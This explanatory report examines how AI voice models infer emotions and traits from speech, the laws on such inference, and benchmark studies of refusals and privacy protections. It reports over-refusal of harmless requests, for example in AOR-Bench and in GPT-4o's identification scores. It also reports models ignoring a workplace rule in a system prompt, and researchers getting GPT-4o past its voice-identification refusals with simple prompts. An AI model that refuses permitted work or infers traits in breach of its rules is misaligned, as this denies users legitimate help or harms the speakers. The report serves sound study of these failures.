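Suppose four people play the same ten seconds of speech to a model and ask, "Is this person upset?" The table shows how the main rules apply to the person or organisation asking.

| Who asks | EU AI Act | GDPR | California's AB 1883, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend, about a caller | No duties for purely personal use | Exempt as personal or household activity | Doesn't apply |
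| An employer, about an employee | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons | Applies | Banned, with an unclear exception for safety |
| A school, about a student | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons | Applies | Protects the school's employees, not its students |
| A clinic, about a patient | Allowed with notice; high-risk duties from December 2027 | Applies, probably as health data | Doesn't apply to patients |

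The European Commission notes that the company supplying the model keeps its duties even when the user, such as the friend, is exempt. The exemption also ends when the use becomes professional, so it doesn't cover a freelance recruiter who plays a candidate's voicemail to the model at home.

The clinic can ask an AI model to infer the patient's emotions because the patient is neither its employee nor its student. The European Commission explicitly excludes from the EU's ban doctors who use emotion recognition during an examination and voice monitors that analyse emergency calls. But if a nurse also speaks on the recording, the clinic has to protect the nurse from any consequences. Illinois is stricter with therapists than the EU. A 2025 law there bars licensed therapists from letting AI "detect emotions or mental states".

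The model often can't distinguish the manager from the friend, and the same problem arises with OpenAI's contract terms. Developer instructions that describe a call-centre product, or a follow-up question about whether to dismiss the speaker, would be clues, but a manager who knows the rule can leave them out.

### What refusing does for compliance

Refusing everyone keeps the employer and the school from getting a prohibited answer from the model, but it also denies the friend and the doctor answers that the law allows. A model that answers everyone lets the employer break the law with one question. Neither the AI Act nor AB 1883 requires a general model to refuse this question, so a developer can't fairly present a blanket refusal as required by them. It can have other reasons for refusing, including the weak evidence for such answers.

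The EU bans inferring race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation from biometric data, whatever the setting. A model that refuses to infer these traits from a voice therefore blocks little that a deployer could lawfully do. The exception is labelling datasets, which a developer can do with other tools.

Refusing to infer emotion may still help the provider. A footnote in the European Commission's guidelines suggests that a system's capability to infer emotions can matter when a company puts it on the market. Read literally, the footnote could cover almost any audio language model, although the Act's definition refers to purpose. A provider that trains its model to decline and forbids customers to ask can argue that the product isn't meant for emotion recognition. That argument is weaker if the model often answers anyway.

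A model's refusal gives the deployer limited legal protection, because some duties arise before the model says anything. If an Illinois company creates a voiceprint without a written release, it has already broken the law, and a later refusal to identify the speaker doesn't undo that. The duty to inform people also depends on what the system does with their voices. A phone line that detects anger in callers' voices and moves those callers to the back of the queue needs a notice, even if the model would refuse to say that a caller is angry.

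An employer also can't shift its responsibility to the model. If a manager in Madrid plays an employee's voicemail to a chatbot and asks whether she is upset, the ban applies to the employer's use of the system. A refusal prevents the inference that time, but if the manager rewords the question and the model answers, the employer is still responsible for breaking the law.

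## How refusals are trained and how often they hold

A voice model asked about a speaker can err by answering when it should decline or by declining when it should answer. Luo and colleagues, in their survey of audio language models, call these errors under-refusal and over-refusal. Developers try to reduce both in post-training, but reducing one can easily increase the other.

### Training a model to refuse and to answer

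For post-training, a developer collects examples that each contain a recording, a question and the reply the model should give. A developer following OpenAI's 2024 rules might write these four about the voicemail:

| Recording | Question | Reply to train |
|---|---|---|
| "Hi, it's me. I'm running late." | Who is calling? | Decline to name the caller |
| "Hi, it's Dana from the clinic." | Who is calling? | Give the name Dana |
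| "Hi, it's me. I'm running late." | What accent is that? | Name the accent, with a hedge |
| "Hi, it's me. I'm running late." | How intelligent is the caller? | Decline to judge |

Training then adjusts the network's internal numbers to make each of these replies more probable. The usual measure of how far the model still has to go is the loss:

loss = −Σᵢ ln P(yᵢ | Z, y₍<ᵢ₎)

Here each yᵢ is a token of the reply the model is trained to give, and Z is the audio and question joined into one sequence. If the model gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 20%, that token adds 1.61 to the loss. At 90%, it adds 0.11. Many developers then have people or another model compare replies, and train the model to favour the preferred ones. OpenAI aligned GPT-4o to human preferences in post-training, and sometimes used its red teamers' findings to generate more data.

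The examples only work as a set. "Who is calling?" has two different right replies, so the model has to use the words in the recording to choose between them. The accent and intelligence questions use the same recording, so the model has to use the question instead. If the developer supplied only the two refusals, the model could reach a very low loss by declining every question about a caller.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes how language models trained to refuse harmful requests come to refuse innocent ones too. Developers fine-tune a model on harmful requests paired with refusals, and the model learns to refuse in response to cues in the wording. Some of those cues are harmless and also appear in innocent requests. A voice model might learn to treat the word "speaker" as such a cue and then decline to count the speakers in a meeting.

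### GPT-4o's scores in 2024

OpenAI tested an early version of GPT-4o and the version it released. The table converts its scores into errors per 1,000 requests.

| Request | Early score | Released score | Early errors | Released errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify a speaker, where the model should refuse | 0.83 | 0.98 | 170 | 20 |
| Identify a speaker, where the model should answer | 0.70 | 0.83 | 300 | 170 |
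| Infer a trait | 0.60 | 0.84 | 400 | 160 |

Between the two versions, answers to identification requests that the model should have refused fell by almost 90%, but wrong refusals fell by less than half. The released model still refused about one in six of the requests it should have answered, such as requests to attribute a famous quotation.

The share of refusals that are mistakes depends on the mix of legitimate and illegitimate requests, which OpenAI didn't publish. Suppose 900 of 1,000 identification requests are legitimate. At the released model's rates, it would wrongly refuse 153 of those and correctly refuse 98 of the other 100, so about 61% of its refusals would be mistakes. If only 100 of the 1,000 requests were legitimate, about 2% of its refusals would be mistakes.

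The trait score is harder to use because it combines two behaviours, refusing some questions and hedging the answers to others. If w is the share of test questions GPT-4o should have refused, then

score = w × (share correctly refused) + (1 − w) × (share correctly hedged)

With equal numbers of prompts that call for a refusal and prompts that call for a hedged answer, a score of 0.84 could mean 98% correct refusals and 70% correct hedges, or the reverse. The 160 errors could be ratings of people's intelligence, refusals to describe an accent, or accents stated too confidently. The ratings could harm a job applicant much more than the refusals, but each error lowers the score by the same amount.

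OpenAI also left out the number of test requests. If only 100 of them were requests the model should refuse, a result of 98% would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 93% to 99%. OpenAI built many of its audio tests by running written requests through a speech synthesiser, and acknowledged that this may not capture the intonation, background noise and overlapping voices of real use.

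### Other researchers' tests of GPT-4o

*A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested the October 2024 version on a benchmark of 180 audio tasks. The model refused nearly every question about a speaker's age or gender. It also declined to judge from a cough whether someone had COVID-19, but it answered questions about emotion and detected stuttering better than the other models did. A sensible rule on health would draw roughly the same line between the cough and the stutter, because a listener can hear a stutter but not an infection.

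GPT-4o's refusals were inconsistent on other tasks. In two tasks, it had to judge whether two clips came from the same speaker. It tended to refuse one and answer the other, which Lin and colleagues attribute to differences in the instructions. It also declined to count speakers, name the genre of a piece of music or say whether a recording was a deepfake. Lin and colleagues suspect that it refused some of the music tasks because they were too hard. A user can't tell whether a refusal is meant to protect someone or happens because the model can't do the task.

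Counting refusals is error-prone. Lin and colleagues searched for words such as "sorry" and also had a language model judge each reply, and on some tasks the two methods disagreed widely. A word search would count "Sorry, she sounds ill" as a refusal, even though the reply infers the speaker's health.

The HearSay benchmark reports refusal rates separately for each of its eight traits. The table lists these rates alongside OpenAI's rules. The last column shows the median across the nine models that Wang and colleagues class as open.

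| Trait | OpenAI's 2024 rule | GPT-4o-Audio | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | Refuse, as appearance | 100% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Income | Refuse, as socioeconomic status | 94.2% | 46.3% | 3.1% |
| Education | Probably refuse | 65.0% | 29.2% | 0.2% |
| Gender | Refuse gender identity; otherwise unclear | 63.4% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| Accent | Answer with a hedge | 54.4% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
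| Social stratum | Refuse, as socioeconomic status | 49.3% | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Age | No published rule | 25.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Health | No published rule | 20.2% | 1.2% | 0.8% |

GPT-4o-Audio did almost exactly what OpenAI intended on weight and income. But it refused to name an accent, which its rules allow, slightly more often than it refused to guess a social stratum, which they forbid. On this test, it had hardly learned to distinguish the two categories. It refused 20% of the questions about whether a stranger was ill and answered the rest.

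Most of the open models answered nearly every question. MiniCPM-o-2.6 was an exception, refusing 95.5% of the questions about income and 85.4% of those about health, but only 0.2% of those about accent. Its responses on accent and income were closer to OpenAI's rules than those of OpenAI's own model.

### Newer models mostly answer

*VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a broader safety benchmark from a different team, reused HearSay clips to test newer models on education, health, income, social stratum and weight. GPT-4o-Audio again refused most questions about income (98%) and weight (91.9%). But it refused only 21% of those about education, compared with 65% in the original test, and 16.8% of those about social stratum, compared with 49.3%.

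With 500 questions on each of these two traits, chance can't explain such large gaps. The tests must have differed in the wording of the questions, the version of the model or the method of counting refusals. A single refusal rate therefore describes a model in one test, and a developer who changes the prompt may get a very different rate.

VoxSafeBench also tested whether models refuse plainly harmful spoken requests, and whether they warn the user or hold back when a sensitive question comes up within earshot of others. The harmful requests in the table are the English ones with clean audio.

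| Model | Refused harmful requests | Refused to infer traits | Warned or held back near bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Audio | 97.0% | 44.7% | 8.3% |
| Kimi-Audio | 98.5% | 16.9% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.1% | 4.3% | 94.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.2% | 2.5% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 98.2% | 0.3% | 14.3% |
| MiMo-Audio | 94.3% | 0.1% | 20.3% |

All six models reliably refuse requests whose wording is harmful, but most don't refuse questions about a stranger's income or health. That probably reflects what their developers chose to train. Gemini 3 Pro was by far the best at protecting the user's privacy from bystanders, but it almost always answered questions about the speaker's own traits, so good behaviour on one kind of privacy doesn't predict good behaviour on the other.

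If the models had refused to answer questions about health, users would have lost very little accurate information. None of the models did better than chance when it answered those questions, including the two that Wang and colleagues also ran in a step-by-step reasoning mode.

### Adding a protective instruction

Retraining is expensive, so a company that builds on someone else's model may prefer to add a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's request. In HearSay, Wang and colleagues used such a prompt to tell six open models not to infer personal attributes, then measured their refusals again.

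| Trait | Without the instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 27.8% | 99.9% |
| Education | 5.2% | 58.0% |
| Social stratum | 7.2% | 55.2% |
| Weight | 17.1% | 54.4% |
| Health | 15.0% | 43.7% |
| Age | 1.2% | 31.6% |
| Accent | 0.1% | 14.5% |
| Gender | 0.9% | 0.9% |

Wang and colleagues report an average refusal rate of 37.7% for weight with the instruction, but the six models' individual figures average 54.4%. The instruction therefore raised refusals on weight by about 37 percentage points, not the 21 they report. Their other averages match the individual figures.

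The same sentence made every model refuse at least 99.8% of the questions about income but had no real effect on refusals of questions about gender. One guess is that the models don't treat gender as private. Another is that they learned to label it from so many examples that one instruction can't override that training.

Refusal rates also differ widely between models, which averages don't show. The instruction raised Kimi-Audio's refusal rate for questions about age from 0.5% to 98%, but MERaLION still answered every question about health, social stratum and weight. A company would have to test its own model on each trait before relying on such an instruction.

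### The workplace emotion test

A narrower instruction can fail too. The Princeton team of He and colleagues gave GPT-4o a rule modelled on the EU's ban on emotion recognition at work. GPT-4o was to label a voice as happy or angry, but refuse if the request concerned a workplace or a school. The team then played it 174 CREMA-D clips of actors reading neutral sentences, in a scenario set in a law office. GPT-4o should have refused every time, but it did so for only 75 clips (43.1%). It always refused when given only a transcript.

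He and colleagues conclude that the sound led the model to disregard its instructions. That is plausible, but refusing may also have been easier with a transcript, because the sentences were emotionally neutral and their text gave the model nothing to base an answer on. A fairer comparison would use transcripts with obviously happy or angry wording. The user's message also pressed the model to answer, so 43.1% is not the rate to expect from a routine request.

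When GPT-4o did answer, it was right on 84.6% of the happy clips and 48.3% of the angry ones, where guessing would give 50%. The only split of the 99 answers that fits those percentages is 33 right out of 39 happy clips and 29 right out of 60 angry ones. GPT-4o therefore labeled 64 clips happy, and 33 of them were. Much of its apparent accuracy on happy clips came from choosing that label too often. An employer who relied on these answers would have broken the rule 99 times and got the emotion wrong in 37 of those cases.

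People can also circumvent trained refusals. In the same team's test of famous voices, GPT-4o declined to name the speaker in no more than 16.1% of the clips of any one person. OpenAI's 98% figure may well be accurate for the requests it tested, but it doesn't measure what a determined user can get the model to say.

### Refusing harmless requests

A developer could fix under-refusal by making the model more cautious about everything. *AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) measures the drawbacks of such caution. It pairs speech that sounds dangerous on its own with background sounds that make it innocent, such as a video game, a kitchen or a sports match. Human reviewers judged 95.3% of a sample of the combined clips harmless. None of the clips involves guessing a speaker's traits, so the results show how audio models handle caution in general.

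All 12 models refused some of the harmless requests. Refusal rates ranged from 17.8% for Qwen2-Audio to 66.2% for a small version of Gemini 2.5. OpenAI's GPT-Audio refused 42.8% overall and 59.1% of the requests set in emergencies, where a refusal could do the most damage.

The models' poor use of the background caused much of the problem. When Yang and colleagues added a written description of it, every model's average rate of wrong refusals fell. Telling GPT-Audio to consider the background and the request together before deciding reduced its rate from 43% to 18%. Yang and colleagues caution that this remedy may also reduce refusals of requests that really are harmful.

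They combine the two kinds of error in one score:

balance = 2 × R × A / (R + A)

R is the share of harmful requests the model refuses, and A is the share of harmless ones it answers. A model that refuses everything or answers everything scores zero. Applying the formula to OpenAI's speaker identification scores gives 0.76 for the early GPT-4o and 0.90 for the released version. GPT-4o clearly improved by this measure, and slightly more of the gain came from answering more harmless requests than from refusing more harmful ones.

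A system prompt that stressed safety raised wrong refusals, in the worst case to 100%. HearSay's protective instruction might also have raised them, but Wang and colleagues measured only how often the models refused questions about traits after receiving it. A model that refuses 99.9% of questions about income might also have started refusing to summarise a voicemail about a pay rise, and the refusal rate alone wouldn't show this.

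Over-refusal can also depend on who is speaking. Qwen3-Omni wrongly refused 49.8% of requests in male voices and 41.8% in female voices, but Yang and colleagues found no consistent pattern across models. In 2024, OpenAI compared three of its own synthetic voices with 27 others and saw no such variation in GPT-4o's safety behaviour.

### Training a model to ignore bystanders

In *Protecting Bystander Privacy via Selective Hearing in Audio LLMs*, Zhan, Sun and colleagues (2025) show that training can teach a model both when to answer and when to refuse. Their recordings have a main speaker and a quieter bystander whom the microphone happens to pick up. They wrote about 75,000 training questions, half about each person. They paired every question with two instructions, one to answer normally and one to refuse if the question concerned the bystander. The model therefore couldn't succeed by always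 refusing or always answering.

The table shows how often two open models refused open-ended questions when instructed to protect the bystander.

| Model | About the bystander, before | After | About the main speaker, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 45% | 92% | 0% | 0% |
| Step-Audio-2-mini | 48% | 96% | 0% | 1% |

Refusals roughly doubled where they were appropriate and were rare elsewhere. Llama-Omni 2, an untrained model, shows that frequent refusals can appear to protect privacy even when a model is not very useful. Under the same instruction, it chose "I don't know" for 87% of multiple-choice questions about the bystander, but correctly answered only 32.9% of those about the main speaker.

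The trained models could still process the bystander's speech. When instructed to answer normally, Qwen2.5-Omni got 82% of the multiple-choice questions about the bystander right, up from 48.2% before training. Zhan and colleagues changed only the language model and left the audio encoder unchanged, so information from the bystander's speech still reached the language model.

Models could also still reveal protected information when they had no option to refuse. When the researchers removed the "I don't know" option but kept the instruction to protect the bystander, Qwen2.5-Omni chose the correct answer 55.4% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Step-Audio-2-mini, which had nearly the same refusal rate, scored 28%.

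These questions were about what bystanders said, and the models refused when instructed to. A developer who wanted a model to describe a stranger's accent but decline to guess their income would need similar pairs of examples about how people sound. Fine-tuning Kimi-Audio to keep flatmates' secrets suggests that the method also works for rules that depend on telling voices apart. It has not yet been tested on rules about inferring traits from a voice.

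### What OpenAI measured in GPT-Live

OpenAI published safety scores for GPT-Live in eight areas: sexual content, illicit behaviour, mental health, personal data, emotional reliance, self-harm, hate and gore. Some test requests came from recordings users had agreed to share, and OpenAI wrote and synthesised others based on its safety policies.

"Personal data" is the closest of these categories to voice inference. GPT-Live-1 scored 0.96 on users' recordings, the same as the older Advanced Voice Mode, and 0.97 on the synthetic requests, where Advanced Voice Mode scored 0.90. OpenAI doesn't specify whether any of those requests asked the model to infer something from a voice, so they may all have been for other personal data, such as somebody's home address.

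OpenAI chose test cases that its existing voice models handled badly, so the scores don't measure how often the models fail in everyday use. A score of 0.96 on personal data implies 40 unsafe replies in every 1,000, but the rate in ordinary conversations is probably lower. Small differences between scores can also be noise. GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82 on emotional reliance in users' recordings, compared with 0.88 for the older model, but OpenAI found that the drop was not statistically significant.

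OpenAI left it to red teamers to test whether GPT-Live-1 identifies speakers or infers sensitive traits, and published no score for either. It also didn't publish how often the model refuses to describe an accent or attribute a quotation. GPT-4o wrongly answered 20 in 1,000 identification requests in 2024, and a company choosing GPT-Live-1 can't tell from these scores whether the newer model does better or worse.

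## Limits that do not rely on the model refusing

A trained refusal has to hold every time someone asks, however they word the question. A developer can instead limit what the language model receives, check what it sends back, or restrict who can ask. The Princeton team that got GPT-4o to name famous voices (He et al.) argues for limiting what the model receives. They apply the principle of least privilege, a rule from computer security that each part of a system should have only the access its job requires. A PDF reader, for example, doesn't need access to the microphone.

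Under this principle, a developer would first ask whether a product needs an end-to-end model and, if so, which parts of the sound it needs. He and colleagues accept that training a model to refuse may be simpler, and that image models raise similar privacy problems. They reply that simple prompts got past GPT-4o's refusals, and that speech is easier to filter than images because a transcript keeps everything a speaker said, while a written description of a photograph loses much of what it shows.

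Dictation needs the least access to the speaker's voice. The speech recogniser has to process the sound, but a language model that tidies up the transcript needs only the text. The recogniser can add a question mark when the speaker's pitch rises.

A customer-service agent that books tables or reads out balances also needs mainly the caller's words. If a bank wants to check that the caller is Dana, a separate voice matcher can do that and pass only "verified" or "not verified" to the language model. An agent meant to respond gently to upset callers needs some information about their tone, but not their accent or voiceprint.

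A pronunciation tutor does need sound. If a learner says "sheep" for "ship", a speech recogniser may write "ship" because it fits the sentence, which hides the mistake. The tutor needs the vowels, stress and intonation, but not the learner's identity. This example comes from He and colleagues, who use it to argue for finer control over audio, which they regard as an open research problem.

### Passing on only the words

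A cascaded system transcribes speech and passes only the text to the language model. This removes pitch, voice quality and accent, so the model cannot use those traits even without disclosing it. The transcript keeps the speaker's words, including any names and symptoms they mention. The speech recogniser still processes the voice, and the company may still have the recording.

When the words are enough for a task, giving the model a transcript instead of audio seems to reduce accuracy only a little. Billa compared four speech models with a cascade, in which Whisper transcribes the audio and a small text model reads the transcript. The cascade beat the three open models at sorting news by topic, judging whether a sentence was positive, and answering common-sense questions. The fourth model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, beat the cascade by about one point on two of the three tasks.

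Noise also affected the cascade less. When Billa added a babble of other voices as loud as the speaker, the cascade lost between 0.5 and 4.2 points of accuracy, while the speech models lost 3.9 to 12.7 points on two of the tasks. On sentiment, Gemini went from two points ahead of the cascade to almost six behind. All these models are now old, so a developer would need to repeat the comparison with current ones.

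### Replacing the voice

Voice anonymisation keeps the speech but makes it sound like someone else. A typical system works in four steps:

1. It separates the recording into speech sounds, a pitch curve and a voiceprint. Some systems also extract a vector for emotion.
2. It replaces the voiceprint with that of an invented or randomly chosen speaker.
3. It may alter the pitch curve, since people also differ in how their pitch moves.
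4. A synthesiser turns the parts back into speech.

*The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 2024 contest that drew 36 systems from 13 teams. The systems had to hide who was speaking but preserve the words and the emotion, so that, for example, a call centre could send recordings to an outside analytics company. The attacker had a copy of the anonymiser and known recordings of each speaker, and trained a voice matcher on anonymised speech. A higher equal error rate for the attacker means better privacy, and 50% means that the attacker is guessing.

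The emotion column gives the average share of clips that a recogniser labelled correctly across four emotions, where guessing would give 25%.

| Method | Attacker's equal error rate | Words transcribed wrongly | Emotion labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original recordings) | 4.6% | 1.85% | 71% |
| Transcribe, then read out in a synthetic voice | 49.5% | 3.75% | 30.6% |
| Random mix of that method and voice conversion | 41.3% | 3.2% | 47% |
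| Voice conversion with an added emotion vector | 34.5% | 2.4% | 61% |

Reading out a transcript hid the speakers almost completely, but the recogniser then identified hardly any of the sad clips. The last method kept most of the emotion but hid the speakers less well. The speakers in the privacy test were reading audiobooks in clean English, so the results may not carry over to a noisy phone call.

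*The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes a follow-up contest in which teams tried to break seven of the anonymisers. The best attacks cut the equal error rate by 7 to 18 percentage points, though it stayed above 25% for the best anonymisers.

An anonymiser can also seem safe when judged by an average error rate and still leave some individuals at serious risk. In *VoxGuard*, Tsaprazlis, Lertpetchpun and colleagues (2025) attacked one anonymiser using 30 known recordings of each speaker. The equal error rate was 36.3% when they compared a new clip with the average of the 30, and 35.1% when they compared it with the closest single recording. They then raised the threshold until only one stranger in 10,000 would be wrongly accepted as a match. At that threshold, the averaging method recognised 0.18% of the true matches and the closest-recording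 method recognised 18.8%, or 52.8% with 200 recordings per speaker. Someone searching a large database would use a similarly strict threshold, so the equal error rate is a poor measure of how safe a person in that database is.

He and his colleagues suggest anonymising the voices in training data too, so that a model never learns which name goes with which voice. That would not stop it from learning to recognise accents.

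### Do the remaining traits still identify someone?

Most anonymisers aim to hide identity, not accent or age. Tsaprazlis and colleagues found that simple classifiers could recover gender and accent almost perfectly from anonymised speech. But the researchers seem to have chosen the replacement voices by gender and accent, so the classifiers may partly have detected the replacements' traits.

*Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective* tests whether such traits are enough to single a person out. It describes 72 celebrities by gender, three age bands, 29 accents and six professions. Based on their true traits, 38.9% had a combination that nobody else in the group shared. When software inferred the traits from many recordings of each person, the figure was 31.9%. Many of the inferred labels were wrong, but a wrong label can single someone out as well as a correct one if the software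 makes the same mistake every time.

The researchers then tested whether an attacker could identify a speaker from the four traits. They inferred the traits from a single clip, looked for the same profile among recordings of known speakers, and picked at random if several people matched. With unaltered speech they named the right person 33% of the time, compared with 1.4% for guessing. After anonymisation they were right 18% to 29% of the time, depending on the system.

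Those success rates may be too high. In another version of the attack, the researchers compared the inferred traits with the celebrities' true ones and reported 38% success against one anonymiser. That can't be a share of all the speakers, because naming the right person required all four traits to be right, and the software got the profession right only 26% of the time on that anonymiser's output. The calculation may have left out people whose profile matched nobody, which would inflate the 18% to 29% as well. However, the software had never trained on anonymised speech, and an attacker who prepared for such speech would probably do better.

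Anonymisation protects speakers less when they belong to a small group. The four traits allow 1,044 combinations, so in a city of a million people an average profile would fit nearly 1,000 of them. Among the 72 staff of a small company, many people would be the only match for their profile. A caller to a national helpline is therefore much better protected than an employee who leaves a message on the company's complaints line.

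A developer can also try to hide a particular trait. *Reference-free Adversarial Sex Obfuscation in Speech* (2025) describes a method that alters speech to conceal the speaker's sex. A classifier not prepared for the method had an equal error rate of 55.38%, compared with 36.88% for an earlier technique. A rate above 50% means the classifier was wrong more often than right, so an attacker who noticed could reverse its answers and do slightly better than chance. If a company uses a model to screen job interviews, hiding applicants' sex this way could reduce a bias that refusal training leaves in place.

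### Removing the speaker inside the encoder

A developer can also train the encoder to drop information about the speaker. Everson and Ostendorf (2026), in *Privacy-preserving Prosody Representation Learning*, did this with an encoder for prosody. They subtracted each speaker's average pitch from the training targets, so that the encoder learned about rises and falls and not about high and low voices. They also trained the encoder against a classifier that tried to recognise the speaker from its output. In simplified form, the encoder minimises

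loss = L_prosody − λ × L_speaker

where L_prosody is its error at predicting prosody, L_speaker is the classifier's error, and λ sets how much the second counts. The minus sign rewards the encoder when the classifier fails.

A new classifier, trained on the finished encoder's output, identified the speaker in 14% of VoxCeleb1 clips. The figure was 41% for the encoder without the two measures and 64% for HuBERT, a widely used speech encoder. The encoder remained just as good at detecting where phrases end and almost as good at detecting stressed syllables. A pronunciation tutor could use it to assess stress and intonation, but would need another source to assess vowels, because the design also removes much of the information about words.

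Still, 14% is a lot when there are 1,251 speakers and guessing would be right less than 0.1% of the time. *SISER* (2026) suggests that this kind of training leaves traces because it pushes the encoder to make the classifier fail without specifying how, and a simple classifier may miss information that a stronger one would find. *SISER* instead trains the encoder until every speaker looks equally likely. *DP-VOXLET* (2026) offers a mathematical guarantee of anonymity, but it faces the same problem, because the guarantee holds only if the part of the encoding that represents the words contains no trace of the speaker.

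*Privacy-Preserving End-to-End Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models* (Kuzmin, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a speaker's identity reaches the language model in two systems that can listen and talk at the same time. An attacker using the internal states of one system, Moshi, had an equal error rate of 6.4%, where a lower rate means speakers are easier to identify. The rate for the other, SALM-Duplex, was 28.5% with an encoder first trained for transcription and 11.2% with one trained to reproduce sound. A developer can therefore get some protection by choosing an encoder trained for transcription.

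Anonymising the sound first raised the rate to 36.9% for Moshi and 34.6% for SALM-Duplex. Building the anonymiser into SALM-Duplex's encoder raised it to 41.0%, but made the model considerably worse at conversation. The original model scored 0.59 on a measure of the quality of its written replies and took its turn correctly 97% of the time. These figures fell to 0.39 and 68% with the built-in anonymiser, but only to 0.55 and 94% when the sound was anonymised first.

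### Checking the reply

An output classifier is a separate program that checks a reply before the user receives it. It doesn't change what the model can infer, but it can block a sentence such as "She sounds ill". A user who gets the model to stop refusing won't necessarily get the reply past the classifier.

To enforce a rule against naming speakers from their voices, the classifier would need the transcript as well as the reply. If the caller said "It's Dana" and the reply names Dana, the classifier can let the reply through. If the reply names the caller but nothing in the transcript identifies them, the model must have used the voice or guessed, and the classifier can block the reply.

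This kind of check adds delay. A voice model starts speaking before it has worked out the whole reply, so the system has to hold back the audio or interrupt the model mid-sentence. The classifier will also block some harmless replies and miss some harmful ones. The classifier's biggest weakness is that it can't detect an inference the reply doesn't state. In their promotion test, He and colleagues told GPT-4o to reply only "Promoted" or "Not", and a classifier couldn't detect from a single verdict that the speaker's voice had affected it.

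### Consent, devices and vetted services

With consent-based enrolment, an assistant recognises only people who have chosen to register their voices and treats everyone else as a guest. The language model can receive a label such as "user 2" instead of the audio. Users can withdraw by deleting their voiceprints.

The matcher has to turn a guest's voice into a voiceprint to find out that the guest isn't a registered user, and the guest never agreed to that. Deleting the voiceprint a second later may not be enough to comply with Illinois law. One partial solution is to run the matcher only when someone presses a button meant for registered users, though a guest could press it too.

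Processing speech on the user's own device keeps recordings and voiceprints away from the company and from anyone who breaks into its servers. It doesn't protect someone who leaves the user a voicemail, because the user is the one asking about them. The device also has to be fast enough. On a single graphics processor, the dialogue models tested by Kuzmin and colleagues ran at 17 to 263 times the speed needed for live conversation. Adding anonymisation reduced that to 1.6 to 2.5 times, which leaves little margin for running them on a phone.

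A company can also keep an inference out of its general model and offer it only to services it has vetted. A clinic that monitors patients' speech might qualify, or an app that describes a speaker's tone to deaf users. The company could ask for evidence that the inference is accurate for the people concerned, and for consent from the people recorded. This would give a clinic access that a blanket refusal denies it. But a deaf person who wants to ask a chatbot about a voicemail would have no organization to apply on their behalf. The company would also vet the service, not each recording, so a clinic's staff could still use it to analyze a job applicant's voice.

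### Tone, accents and open models

Withholding the sound can lose meaning carried by tone, so a sarcastic complaint may read as praise in a transcript. In Billa's tests, the cascade labelled emotion in *Friends* about as well as Gemini did (51.8% and 51.9%) but was worse at detecting sarcasm (60.0% and 68.1%). Models that make better use of tone would lose more if they received only a transcript. Least privilege means giving a model only what its task needs, so it doesn't require every product to use text. A developer could also add a few tags to the transcript, such as "[whispering]" or "[long pause]", and leave out the rest of the voice.

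Another objection to a cascade is that speech recognisers tend to make more mistakes with accents that are rare in their training data, and the language model can't go back to the sound to correct them. People with those accents therefore get worse service in exchange for privacy. This is a serious drawback, but an end-to-end model doesn't reliably avoid it. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues found that speech models that received the sound still gave less helpful replies to speakers with some accents. Transcription errors are at least easier to catch, because a developer can count them for each accent and a user can correct the text on a screen. Anonymisation may add errors of its own, and Tomashenko and colleagues call for tests of whether it works equally well across accents, ages and speech disorders.

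Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose internal numbers are public, and run it without any of these limits. They can also run it without refusals, and most open models rarely refuse questions about a speaker anyway. Removing speaker information from the encoder before release would make misuse harder, because a user would have to restore the missing ability. But restoring it isn't very hard. Thebaud and colleagues gave a small language model the ability to match voices by connecting it to an existing voiceprint system. Limits on a company's own product can still protect the people who call that company.

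## Who is harmed by an answer and who by a refusal

An answer about a voice can affect the person who asks, the person who spoke and anyone who later acts on the answer. Sometimes these are all the same person. When they aren't, the speaker is usually the one who could be harmed most, despite having the least say in the matter.

| Who asks about whom | Who consents | Who gains from a correct answer | Who bears an error | Can the speaker contest it? |
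|---|---|---|---|---|
| A speaker about their own voice | The speaker | The speaker | Mostly the speaker | Yes, or simply ignore it |
| A user about someone else | The user, but rarely the speaker | The user, and sometimes the speaker | Both of them | Only if the user mentions it |
| A company about its customers | Customers, at most by staying on the line after a notice | Mainly the company | The customer | Rarely, because few learn the result |
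| An authority about a suspect | Often nobody | The public | The suspect, and the public if the culprit goes free | In court, if the authority discloses it |

Someone rehearsing for an interview who asks "Do I sound nervous?" chose to make the recording and knows better than any model how they feel. A transgender woman practising her voice may want to know whether strangers would hear it as female, and a model that refuses every question about gender won't tell her. But a model can't confirm whose voice it is. A jealous husband can upload his wife's voicemail and claim it as his own. A developer could let the model answer more questions in live conversation than about uploaded files, but a user could still play a recording aloud during the conversation.

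When a user asks about someone else, the speaker has normally agreed only to let the user hear the message. A correct answer may still help the speaker, for instance if it prompts a friend to call back and the friend finds him ill. A wrong answer may start a quarrel, which the two can resolve if the friend explains that the idea came from a model. But the same kind of request can come from an abuser who asks every evening whether their partner sounds guilty, and the partner has no such chance to correct the model.

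A customer who hears that software will analyse the call can hang up, but may then go without the insurance or refund. The company loses little from each misjudged caller and may never learn of the mistake. The Dutch data protection authority calls emotion recognition, including in customer service, "dubious and risky", according to MLex's *Using AI for emotion recognition is ‘risky,’ Dutch privacy regulator warns*. The philosopher Alexandra Prégent (2022), in *Emotion Recognition Software*, argues that states and companies should not monitor people's emotions at all.

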